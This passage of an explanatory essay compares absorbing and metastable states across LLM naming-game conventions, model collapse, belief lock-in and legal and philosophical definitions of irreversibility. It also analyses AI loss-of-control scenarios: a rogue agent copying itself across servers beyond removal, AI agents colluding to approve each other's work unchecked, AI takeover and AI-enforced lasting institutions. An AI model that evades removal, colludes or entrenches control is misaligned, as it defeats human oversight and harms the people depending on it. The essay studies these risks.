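With h = 0.01, α = 0.5 and m = 1, this is 54 percent for 8 agents and nearly 100 percent for 800. Tanaka saw the same contrast when GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

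Some populations of language models need little negotiation to agree, mainly because their agents share a preference from the start. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), 24 agents chose among ten names. In five models whose records allow a check, the agents matched in every one of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. When each agent received the list in its own random order, these models still settled on a common name, but took 75 to 129 interactions.

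### Why the noise vanishes at full agreement

In Tanaka's model, a message is more random when the speaker is more undecided. Its variance is (1 − Σpᵢ²)/m, where pᵢ is the probability the speaker gives to word i. If every agent gives the same word a probability of 1, the variance is zero. Every speaker then says the word that every listener already holds, so the exit rate from full agreement is exactly zero.

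Whether a population ever reaches an absorbing state depends on α. Tanaka proves that it does for α = 1, where the model has finitely many states once every agent has listened at least once. He does not claim this for α below 1, where a listener keeps a share 1 − α of its old probabilities, so a word that once had a positive probability can become very improbable but never impossible.

The population still approaches agreement. The average probability of each word stays the same in expectation at every step, and a bounded quantity with this property must converge. The average can converge only if messages stop changing the listeners' probabilities, which requires all agents to converge on the same word.

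If 24 agents with α = 0.2 each still give a second word a probability of 1 in 1,000, that probability keeps shrinking as long as nobody says the word. The expected number of times that someone says it before it fades away is 0.001·24/0.2, or 0.12, so there is an 89 percent chance that nobody ever says it again. The word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually taking over. The population keeps approaching an absorbing state but never enters it.

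Real language-model agents differ from this in two ways. The agents in Tanaka's experiments remember only ten words, so an abandoned word can disappear from their memories. But an agent that remembers the same word ten times may still say another one, because under ordinary settings the language model gives every permitted word some probability. The small probability of saying another word, ε, acts like a mutation rate, and is exactly zero only if the software always selects the most probable word or discards improbable ones.

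If ε is positive, full agreement is not absorbing, and how long it lasts depends on how listeners react to a stray word. If they repeat words in proportion to how often they have heard them, agreement lasts about 1/ε rounds of N interactions, as uniformity does in a population under neutral mutation. If they follow the majority word in memory, a single stray word has no effect, and the duration of agreement could grow exponentially with N, as it does in the coordination game. Tanaka's runs lasted 30 rounds, which is too short to distinguish these cases.

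### What a consensus threshold can establish

Researchers can run much longer simulations if they replace the language model with a table of its choices. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used tables from four language models. Each table gives the probability of each of two words for every possible memory of the last five interactions. They simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents with eleven word pairs and four kinds of network. They counted a population as having reached consensus once the recent share of successful interactions exceeded 0.98, and a run could last up to 100,000 rounds of N interactions.

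This criterion cannot establish that consensus is absorbing. If every agent says the other word 1 percent of the time forever, the population still passes the test, because two agents disagree in just under 2 percent of their interactions. With 10,000 agents, that is about 200 uses of the other word in every round. The convergence time is the first round in which the success rate crosses the threshold, and the rate could later fall back below it.

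The time limit doesn't settle whether an agreement is absorbing either, since observing no escape in a finite time can't show that the escape time is infinite. The table of choices could settle it. If both words have a positive probability for every possible memory, the population can reach every combination of memories from every other, so there is no absorbing state, however long an agreement lasts.

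Some of the simulations show that consensus can end by itself. Passaro and colleagues started populations of 10,000 agents with memories full of successful interactions on one word, then looked for the smallest minority of stubborn agents that would overturn this consensus in at least half of 200 runs. In 15 conditions, the consensus ended that often without any stubborn agents, so it was not an absorbing state. All 15 used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, and started from consensus on "her" rather than "his" or on "short" rather than "tall".

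The opposite also occurred with the pairs "young/old" and "more/less": small, well-mixed populations of Llama agents reached consensus, but those above a critical size stayed in a mixture of both words. A metastable mixture whose escape time grows quickly with N would behave this way, although the simulations don't measure that time.

On a network where each of 1,000 agents had four random neighbours, 10 percent of the runs with "more/less" reached consensus, half of them within 508 rounds. If the populations had first settled in the mixture and then escaped at a constant rate, the median time to consensus in these runs would have been close to 49,000 rounds. Most of them therefore probably reached consensus before the mixture was established. Similarly, when populations start near an Allee threshold, some die out early and the others last.

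The network can also remove the mixture. With "young/old", every run reached consensus when each agent kept the same four random neighbours, even with 100,000 agents, but no run did when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before each interaction. Consensus therefore depended on lasting contact between the same agents, which a model of a well-mixed population leaves out.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, call the consensus states of the naming game absorbing. That is correct for the classical game, in which an agent that knows only one word can say only that word. Their own agents, however, ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash with its default settings and could return any of the ten letters they chose among. In 432 runs with 16 agents each, populations on more centralized networks tended to settle into several groups with different letters.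 This fragmentation lasted at least until the runs ended after 1,600 interactions, but neither it nor the agreement reached in other runs is necessarily permanent.

### Committed minorities

To test whether a population can leave an established agreement, researchers can add committed agents, which always say the same word and never learn, rather than wait for a rare accident. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that a sufficiently large committed minority can overturn a convention among language-model agents. Passaro and colleagues report that the share required ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the language model.

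Bin Tareaf describes one such change in a population of 24 agents that ran on the model Qwen3-32B. All the agents had agreed on a name when six of them began to insist on another, and after 162 interactions everyone used the new name. By then each agent had taken part in about 13 interactions on average and remembered only its last five, so the old name had time to disappear from their memories. Bin Tareaf presents this single run of one model as an illustration, not as additional evidence.

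His wider tests covered twelve models. In seven of them, a committed minority of at most 40 percent overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. Two of these seven needed a minority of 20 percent, and the other five needed 30 percent or more. In two other models no tested minority succeeded, though a larger minority or a longer run might have.

These experiments show that agents will abandon a shared word if they hear another often enough. They don't measure how long the agreement would last without committed agents, because those agents change the transition rates. With six agents always saying B, the population can no longer be in a state where everyone says A. The six are comparable to a constant stream of infected visitors.

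Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simpler agents, without language models, that always adopt the majority behaviour among their neighbours, counting both present and remembered observations. Committed agents move through the network by exchanging places with their neighbours. In many configurations the population always adopted the committed agents' behaviour, given enough time. Full adoption is absorbing in this model because every new observation then supports the new behaviour and the rule is deterministic. The old convention is not absorbing, since committed agents can displace it. Some runs reached the time limit before full adoption, so they give only a lower bound on the time required.

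The share of committed agents required also depends on their position in the network. On the most unequal network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median share was 3 percent when the committed agents had the most neighbours, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they had the fewest neighbours.

The size of the minority needed to overturn an agreement also depends on which convention replaces it. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) compared direct changes from one convention to another with changes that pass through intermediate conventions. An intermediate convention can reduce the minority required, but routes that do this are rare. Intermediate states play the same role in Ellison's analysis of mutations. The thresholds that Flint and colleagues report come mainly from a deterministic model of very large populations. Such a model cannot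 show whether a convention that resists small minorities is absorbing or metastable.

### Model collapse as an absorbing chain

A language model trained on its own output can lose variety through the same kind of drift. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls this model collapse and gives a simple argument for where it ends. Suppose a model can produce a finite number of different outputs. It generates a sample of M outputs, and the next model learns the frequencies in that sample exactly. That model then generates M new outputs, and so on.

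An output with probability q is missing from a sample of M outputs with probability (1 − q)^M. Once it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it never returns. If all M outputs are the same, every later sample contains only that output, so this state is absorbing. There are finitely many possible samples, and each has a positive probability of being followed by a sample with only one distinct output. By the proof for finite chains, the process therefore ends with one repeated output with probability 1. The probability that a given output is the one that survives equals its probability in the original distribution.

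Population geneticists call this process the neutral Wright-Fisher model, which replaces the whole population in each generation. With M = 1,000, an output that makes up one in a thousand of the original data has a 37 percent chance of being lost after one generation and an 84 percent chance after ten. If two outputs each start with half the data, their shares typically shift by about 5 percentage points in ten generations, and one of them is lost after about 1,400 generations on average. This time grows in proportion to M, so with a realistic training set, reaching the absorbing state would take far more than any plausible number of retrainings, and the practical concern is the early loss of rare outputs.

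The experiments by Shumailov and colleagues also concern this early stage. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later generation on text generated by the previous one. The models got worse over the generations, but they did not end up producing a single repeated text.

The exit rate is again exactly zero only if a model never produces anything absent from its training data. Shumailov and colleagues argue that their result extends to real models because computers store a model's parameters with limited precision, which makes the number of states finite. But a finite number of states doesn't make any exit rate zero. A language model trained on only one text may still give other texts a tiny probability, so it could produce one of them, and that text could enter its successor's training data. Repeating the original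 text would then be a long-lived state but not an absorbing one.

### Keeping or adding real data

Real data can bring back what the model has lost. In a variant of their experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every round of training, and the models declined only slightly. The two-output example shows why it matters how developers use real data. Suppose both outputs are equally common in the real data, and each model generates new outputs as before.

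| Training set of each generation | Effect on the two outputs | Is a single output absorbing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs of the previous model | One is lost after about 1,400 generations | Yes |
| The same, but each item has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from fresh real data | Long periods with only one output, each lasting about 2 million generations on average | No |
| 900 outputs and the same 100 real examples, 50 of each kind | Shares fluctuate around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points | The training set never contains only one output |
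| The original 1,000 examples and all outputs so far | Shares settle, typically within 1 or 2 points of 50% | The training set never contains only one output |

In the second row, real data act like rare mutation. In the third row, the kept examples prevent the state from arising. In the last row, the collection grows, each new batch changes the shares less than the one before, and the total change stays small even over infinitely many generations. This process has neither absorption nor a metastable state.

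Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for linear regression. If each generation's data replace the earlier data, the error keeps growing, but if the data accumulate, the error stays below a fixed limit.

Later work has tested less favourable conditions. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, compared ways of using real and generated data to fit simple statistical models and fine-tune language models. Models collapsed when generated data replaced all the real data, but not when both accumulated. When both accumulated but each model could train only on a sample of fixed size, performance declined slowly. Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed for regression problems that even one generated example per thousand can stop a larger training set from improving the model.

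These results conflict less than they seem to, because "collapse" has several meanings. Shumailov and colleagues argue that it ends in an absorbing state. Dohmatob and colleagues use the word to mean that errors stop shrinking as the data grow. This involves no absorbing state, and developers could reverse it by training a new model on real data alone. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of the term in the literature in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*.

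### The lock-in model

An AI model's output can also return to its training data through people who have adopted what it told them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines this loop in a mathematical model with one AI system and N − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown number and keep taking noisy measurements. The AI combines its measurements with the people's beliefs, and each person combines their own measurements with the AI's belief. The AI and the people treat each other's beliefs as independent evidence, although those beliefs partly reflect their own earlier ones.

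The AI gives each person's belief the weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief the weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. These weights are different from the birth rates λ_n in the population models.

In this model, confidence means precision, the inverse of a belief's variance. The AI's confidence passes to every person with weight λ₂ and returns from all N − 1 of them with weight λ₁. After two steps it has therefore been multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the new measurements come on top. The threshold lies at

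(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

Below this threshold, recycled confidence fades, new measurements dominate, and the beliefs converge to the true value. Above it, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while the measurements add far less at each step. The beliefs then freeze near a value that reflects the errors of the earliest measurements. With 100 people, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of several values. The beliefs converged to the truth at 0.9 and to a false value in every run at 1.1.

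The threshold resembles R0 = 1 because in both cases something grows if each unit produces more than one new unit. Here confidence grows, and the population comes ever closer to its final belief without reaching it exactly, much like Tanaka's agents with α below 1. This is not a metastable state, which a rare fluctuation could end. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the beliefs converge to the true value with probability zero.

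This permanence depends on the trust weights staying constant. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1.1 for 200 steps, the recycled confidence grows by a factor of about 14,000. If people then become more sceptical and the product falls to 0.9, the recycled confidence returns to its original size after about 180 steps. Meanwhile, new measurements keep accumulating, so the beliefs move back towards the truth. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, but in their model a lasting loss of trust would reverse it.

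They also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents that repeatedly consulted an AI authority about a contested opinion. The authority formed its view from the agents' own statements. On all four topics the agents' opinions converged, usually close to one end of the scale. The simulations did not give the agents new evidence afterwards, so they show a loss of diversity but not whether the agents could recover from it.

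The evidence from real users is less direct. Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT. On moral, political and religious subjects, the diversity of ideas in users' messages declined over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. By their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes they could examine. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after such changes, but only two effects were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and note that other events at the time could have contributed. A one-year decline in diversity is compatible with lock-in, but also with a change that users would later reverse.

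## What "irreversible" means in climate science, law and writing on AI risk

Climate scientists, lawmakers and writers on AI risk often call something irreversible without saying which of two things they mean:

- **Strict irreversibility.** No way back exists. The chance of return is zero over any length of time, as in an absorbing state.
- **Irreversibility relative to a horizon.** The way back takes much longer than the period someone cares about. If a system escapes at a constant rate, the chance of return within a horizon T is 1 − e^(−T/τ). That is about 10 percent if τ is ten times T, and 1 percent if τ is a hundred times T.

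An absorbing state is irreversible in both senses, but a metastable state is irreversible only over a short enough time horizon.

### Climate science

The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given time scale if recovery through natural processes takes "substantially longer than the time scale of interest" (Sixth Assessment Report, glossary). Whether a change is irreversible can therefore depend on the time scale chosen. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) cites two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a political horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The loss of an ice sheet that needed 3,000 years to grow back would be irreversible on the political horizon,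 but not on an ethical horizon of 10,000 years.

The IPCC's earlier glossary, in the Fifth Assessment Report, compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the disturbed state. Taken literally, this means that a forest that burns down in a week and grows back in 80 years is irreversibly lost. Under the newer wording, it is not irreversibly lost for someone who plans 200 years ahead. The lasting infection in the SIS model with R0 = 2 and N = 100 is metastable, yet it meets both definitions of irreversible for a horizon of a thousand infection durations, because it becomes established within about ten durations and lasts 128 million.

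Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 articles on environmental change in which reversibility or irreversibility plays a substantial part. Only a quarter define either term. Some use "irreversible" in a relative sense that depends on human time scales, and others use it in a categorical sense, to mean that no reversal is possible. Buhr and colleagues list extinction, total collapse and heavy water pollution as examples of the categorical sense. But people can sometimes clean polluted water, so this list may include cases that are only hard to reverse.

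Some researchers call a change irreversible if the system fails to recover when the cause returns to its earlier level, a criterion that doesn't involve time. Lenton uses it in a 2014 article that Buhr and colleagues quote. A larger change in the cause may still bring the system back. Suppose a lake turns murky when farms release 10 tonnes of fertilizer a year into it, and clears only when they release less than 4. Cutting the fertilizer to 9 tonnes won't clear the lake, so the change is irreversible in Lenton's sense, but cutting it to 3 will. In a random population model, the equivalent of cutting the fertilizer would be changing the transition rates, as committed agents do when they overturn a convention.

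The word can also serve mainly as a warning. Buhr and colleagues found another 319 articles that use the terms without elaborating, and 38 percent of these contain a warning.

### Irreversible disruption in EU law

Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure is one type of serious incident. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report such a disruption to national authorities within two days of learning of it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same phrase in its definition of a serious AI incident. Its definition of an ordinary AI incident requires only a disruption of critical infrastructure, which can be temporary.

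The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not say how long a disruption has to last. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists signs that a disruption is irreversible:

- Operators have to rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available.
- The disruption contaminates water, soil or air.
- Essential records, such as patient data, are lost and nobody can reliably reconstruct them.
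- A critical site, such as a rail junction or power substation, is out of action, and repairing or replacing it takes years.
- A satellite is lost, and replacing it typically takes years.

Only the lost records clearly fit the strict definition. There is a known way to restore the substation, and the operator may already have ordered the parts. The Commission still calls the damage "permanent", so here the word can describe damage that takes several years to repair.

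Another difference is that the IPCC counts only natural recovery, whereas the Commission considers repair and replacement by people. A destroyed substation never recovers naturally, but a supplier may be able to replace it in three years. A polluted lake might recover naturally in 500 years, or in ten if engineers clean it. Whether a state is irreversible therefore depends on both the time horizon and the kinds of recovery that count.

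A strict definition would make the reporting rule hard to apply, since nobody can establish within two days that a disruption can never be reversed. If this is still unclear by the deadline, the European Commission wants the provider to submit an initial report anyway. Other EU law seems to use the word more strictly. The draft guidance cites the Environmental Crime Directive, which covers damage that is "irreversible or long-lasting". The second term would be redundant if every long-lasting change were irreversible.

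*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft considers only failures of a single system on a single occasion, and argues that it should also cover cumulative harm from several interacting systems. This matters for irreversibility because a series of disruptions could cause lasting damage even if operators repaired each one within days.

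*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting rules. The EU has since postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

### Loss of control over AI

Definitions of losing control over AI differ on whether people can regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare several in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, describes AI systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio,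 also includes this condition. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal sets no condition about recovery, so its definition could cover a system that briefly departs from its instructions before its operators correct it.

"No clear path" describes what people know, which may differ from what is possible. People may see no path because none exists, because the only one takes centuries, or because they haven't found it yet. They may also believe there is a path when there isn't one. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else has good reason to hope that resistance will succeed.

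Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of control loss, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A deviation causes limited harm and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and potentially very costly to contain, but containment is possible. Strict loss of control is "maximally severe and permanent"; their example is human extinction. Bounded loss of control is therefore reversible by definition, though the definition sets no time limit for reversing it, and strict loss of control is irreversible in the strict sense.

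This leaves no obvious place for events that are permanent but less severe, such as the loss of an archive that nobody can reconstruct. Stix and colleagues also placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity and persistence, but used economic impact as a proxy for both. A disaster that people can repair may therefore look more persistent than a permanent one that costs less.

They leave human disempowerment out of their classification because of its uncertain nature. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, warns that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, and calls this loss "effectively irreversible". "Effectively" suggests that a way back may exist but would be no use in practice. The phrase does not specify whether it would take too long, cost too much or be too unlikely to succeed.

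### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves notes that Ord also means permanent destruction, although his definition omits the word "permanent".

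A permanent state never ends, but it is strictly irreversible only if it could not have ended. A dictatorship with a mean escape time of a billion years is metastable, but if humanity dies out after a million years, the dictatorship will probably have been permanent for humanity.

Whether Bostrom's and Ord's definitions are strict depends on the meaning of "potential". Greaves first considers taking it to mean the value of the best future still possible. On this reading, any loss is strictly irreversible, because a future that has become impossible can't become possible again. The futures still open to humanity then behave like an absorbing set.

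She rejects this reading for two reasons. First, perhaps no future ever becomes literally impossible. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. Such a return, like the return to a full urn in the Ehrenfest model, is possible but far too rare to matter. If the best future remains possible even after extinction, nothing would count as an existential catastrophe.

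Her other reason is a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A global dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future can still happen, so potential in this sense has hardly fallen, yet Greaves thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe.

She therefore prefers a definition based on expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that either 90 percent or 50 percent would be a reasonable threshold. Suppose that life under the dictatorship is worth no more than extinction and that an overthrow would restore everything. The takeover removes 99 percent of the expected value, so it counts under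 either threshold. With a 20 percent chance of an overthrow, it would count only under the 50 percent threshold.

This definition also depends on a horizon, which is how long humanity's future would otherwise last. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, each worth the same, and people have the same chance of overthrowing the dictatorship each year, after which it never returns. If this takes 10,000 years on average, the takeover removes only about 1 percent of the future's expected value. The mean escape time would have to be about 630,000 years to remove half of that value, and about 4.7 million years to remove 90 percent. A metastable state can therefore be an existential catastrophe if its escape time is comparable to the length of the future. If people do escape when this was unlikely, Greaves suggests describing it as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential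 eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value by a similarly large amount.

A definition based on expected value doesn't require the harm to last. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century who live in torment. After 2200 everything returns to normal, but the suffering could outweigh the value of the whole later future. To exclude such cases, she considers also requiring permanence, meaning that welfare stays lower for as long as humanity could have existed. This requirement also depends on a time horizon.

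In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill use a looser notion, a state that the world tends to stay in for a very long time. This covers both absorbing and metastable states, so it would include institutions that advanced AI kept in place for millions of years, even if they could still fall.

### Irreversibility as a probability

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the word a different role. They consider three endpoints: human extinction, permanent loss of the capacity to sustain or rebuild civilization, and permanent loss of human influence over civilization's future. They then define irreversibility as the probability that at least one of these endpoints occurs if AI causes or contributes to a global catastrophe. If C is the catastrophe and E is the occurrence of at least one endpoint, then

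I_cat = P(E | C).

The probability that both happen is P(C)·I_cat. The probability of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe has to be added separately, for instance when people gradually hand over their influence.

I_cat expresses uncertainty about how events will turn out. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that it doesn't measure a physical property or describe an outcome that has already happened. A value of 0.9 does not mean the world is nine-tenths of the way to an absorbing state.

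I_cat can also rise while the overall risk falls. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe and that two of those 10 end in permanent loss, so I_cat is 20 percent. A safety measure then prevents seven of the catastrophes, including one that would have been permanent. One of the remaining three still ends in permanent loss, so I_cat rises to 33 percent, even though the number of catastrophes ending in permanent loss has halved.

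Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against inferring that a disaster is permanent because society has not recovered by some date. Take two disasters, each with a 90 percent chance that society has not recovered after a century. In the first, there is a 90 percent chance that no way back exists, and if one does exist, society recovers within a few years. In the second, a way back certainly exists, but society has a 10 percent chance of finding it in each century. The chance that society still hasn't recovered stays at 90 percent in the first case, but in the second it falls to 35 percent after 1,000 years and about 0.003 percent after 10,000 years.

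Their endpoints may be less strict than the word "permanent" suggests. For the loss of human influence, they require that no "realistic" means of restoring it remain. Greaves points out that any distinction between realistic and merely conceivable possibilities must depend on their probability. A way back with a tiny probability per century might not count as realistic, but people would probably find it given enough centuries.

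### The definitions compared

| Source | Condition for irreversibility or permanent loss | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Buhr and colleagues, categorical sense | No reversal is possible | Strict |
| Stix and colleagues, strict loss of control | The harm is maximally severe and permanent, as in extinction | Strict |
| Greaves, first reading of "potential" | The best future is no longer possible | Strict |
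| IPCC, Sixth Assessment Report | Natural recovery takes much longer than the time scale of interest | Relative to a horizon |
| European Commission, draft guidance | In most of the examples, repair or replacement is slow, sometimes taking years | Mostly relative to a horizon |
| Greaves, expected value | Humanity's future loses a large fraction of its expected value | Relative to the length of that future |
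| Greaves and MacAskill | The world tends to remain in the state for a very long time | Relative to a horizon |
| AI Act | The disruption is "serious and irreversible" | Ambiguous |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | There is no clear path to regaining control | Ambiguous |
| Kulveit and colleagues | The loss of influence is "effectively irreversible" | Ambiguous |
| Bostrom; Ord | Humanity's potential is permanently destroyed | Ambiguous, depending on "potential" |
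| Sienicki and Sienicki, loss of human influence | The loss is permanent and no realistic means of restoration remain | Ambiguous, depending on "realistic" |

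## Whether an AI failure that is irreversible in practice is absorbing or metastable

An AI failure that is irreversible relative to some horizon could be either absorbing or metastable. A short argument suggests that it is nearly always metastable:

1. A state is absorbing only if every exit rate is exactly zero.
2. Most of the AI failures that people have proposed leave at least one exit with a positive rate.
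3. These failures would establish themselves much faster than they would end.
4. Most of them are therefore metastable.

Step 1 is the definition. Step 3 is necessary because a positive exit rate alone doesn't make a state metastable. For example, a power cut that takes an hour to spread and an hour to repair has a positive exit rate but isn't metastable. Most failures that are irreversible in practice would satisfy step 3, although a slow loss of human influence might never settle into a stable condition.

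Step 2 is the disputed step. Defending it for a particular failure requires only one way out that has some chance of happening, while refuting it requires ruling out every way out, including those nobody has thought of. But a merely imagined way out has no known rate, so one has to examine each kind of failure separately.

### Human extinction

Extinction is the clearest exception to step 2. In a model that counts living people, the birth rate is zero once nobody is left. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the loss of a population that can reproduce. Twenty survivors who are all past childbearing age are not extinct, but they cannot rebuild the population without new technology. Their state is not absorbing, because they will eventually die, but together with extinction it forms an absorbing set.

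Even extinction is less clearly absorbing if the system's boundary is drawn more widely. Frozen cells and genome records would outlast the last person, and someone with the right technology might use them to recreate people, much as researchers rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. Nobody would be left to try this after an asteroid impact, but AI systems would remain after an AI takeover. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, that AI systems that had killed humanity would probably go on building a civilization. They might never want to recreate people, but it is hard to show that the rate of return from extinction is exactly zero. Extinction through AI is therefore less certain to be absorbing than extinction through an asteroid.

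The absence of civilization is a different state from the absence of humans, and it could end even if humans never returned. If people died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would build a technological civilization before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50 percent. If both chances were exactly 50 percent, the region would have a 25 percent chance of staying without a civilization.

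### Spreading agents and harmful conventions

Suppose an unwanted AI agent spreads across 1,000 servers. Each copy sends an average of two new copies to random servers before an operator removes it, and a copy that reaches an occupied server fails. This is the SIS model with R0 = 2 and N = 1,000. About 500 servers host the agent at any time, and the agent would take about 10⁸³ lifetimes of a single copy to die out by chance. As with an epidemic, the failure is metastable, and the only absorbing state is the one with no copies left.

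That escape time holds only if the operators never change their methods. If they begin to block three-quarters of the copying attempts, R0 falls to 0.5 and the last copy disappears after about eleven lifetimes on average. The agent might find new ways to spread and raise R0 again. A forgotten backup could also restore the agent later, in which case the clean state is not absorbing either.

A harmful convention among AI agents, such as approving one another's work without checking it, is absorbing only if no agent can ever do anything else. Language models that sample their output don't meet this condition, and people can also retrain or replace the agents. Suppose the convention would last a million years on its own, but operators replace the agents at a rate of 0.05 a year. The exit rates add up, so the convention lasts about 20 years on average, and its stability among the agents hardly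 matters. But if the operators are themselves AI agents that follow the convention, they may never replace the others.

### Human disempowerment

Disempowerment is harder to classify because the loss of influence alone doesn't determine the exit rates. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but point out that a similar loss may be temporary in one society and permanent in another. One society might still have engineers who can run the power grid without AI, while the other has none. A Markov chain would have to include this difference in its states.

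Sienicki and Sienicki do not consider dependence on AI or a temporary transfer of decisions enough to make disempowerment permanent. As long as people survive, the AI systems might break down, or people might organise and replace them. Nobody knows the rates of these exits, but no one has shown that they are zero.

MacAskill describes another case, in which the people in power could change course at any time but won't. The exit rate then depends on how likely they are to change their minds. He also discusses people who might use future technology to modify their own beliefs, such as a zealot who makes his faith immune to evidence. The zealot would be trying to set the rate of exit through a change of mind to zero, but someone else could still overthrow him.

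In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the view that the future depends entirely on whether AI systems share human goals, with humans permanently disempowered if they don't. They expect rapid technological change to bring a series of "hard-to-reverse decisions", a phrase that fits metastable states better than absorbing ones.

### The case for AI-enforced institutions

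The most detailed case for a nearly permanent outcome concerns institutions that AI systems run and defend. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution built on AGI could feasibly pursue almost any set of goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years, but they don't claim that this is likely.

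Past regimes fell because other states invaded, leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or people rebelled. Nazi Germany, which Hitler meant to last a thousand years, fell to invasion after 12. Finnveden and colleagues argue that none of these causes has to persist. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI officials would not age, and AI soldiers that shared the government's goals would not join a coup. A government with overwhelming power would also be unlikely to be overthrown by a group with a new technology.

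Their argument has three parts: preserving the institution's goals, keeping AI systems loyal to them, and preventing disruption from outside.

The founders who write a constitution can't explain how it applies to a problem they never imagined. AGI would make it possible to preserve the founders' goals by storing a whole mind, either an emulated human brain or an AI that had studied their views in detail. Later officials could start it up and ask how the constitution applies to the new problem.

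To protect the stored mind from errors, the institution could keep several copies and correct any bit that differs from the majority. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others, and that the institution compares and repairs the copies once a year. For a mind that takes up 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, errors that the majority vote fails to correct would occur this often:

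| Copies | Uncorrected errors in the whole mind |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 million a year |
| 11 | one every 2 years |
| 21 | one every 2.9 trillion years |
| 31 | one every 3·10²⁴ years |

The number of copies corresponds to the system size N in a population model. Each additional pair multiplies the mean time to an error by more than 250, but no number of copies makes that time infinite. More efficient codes achieve similar reliability with much less storage. All these methods assume that errors are largely independent, but Finnveden and colleagues note that a meteorite would destroy every bit in a computer at once. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places, so that only a global disaster or deliberate action could destroy them all.

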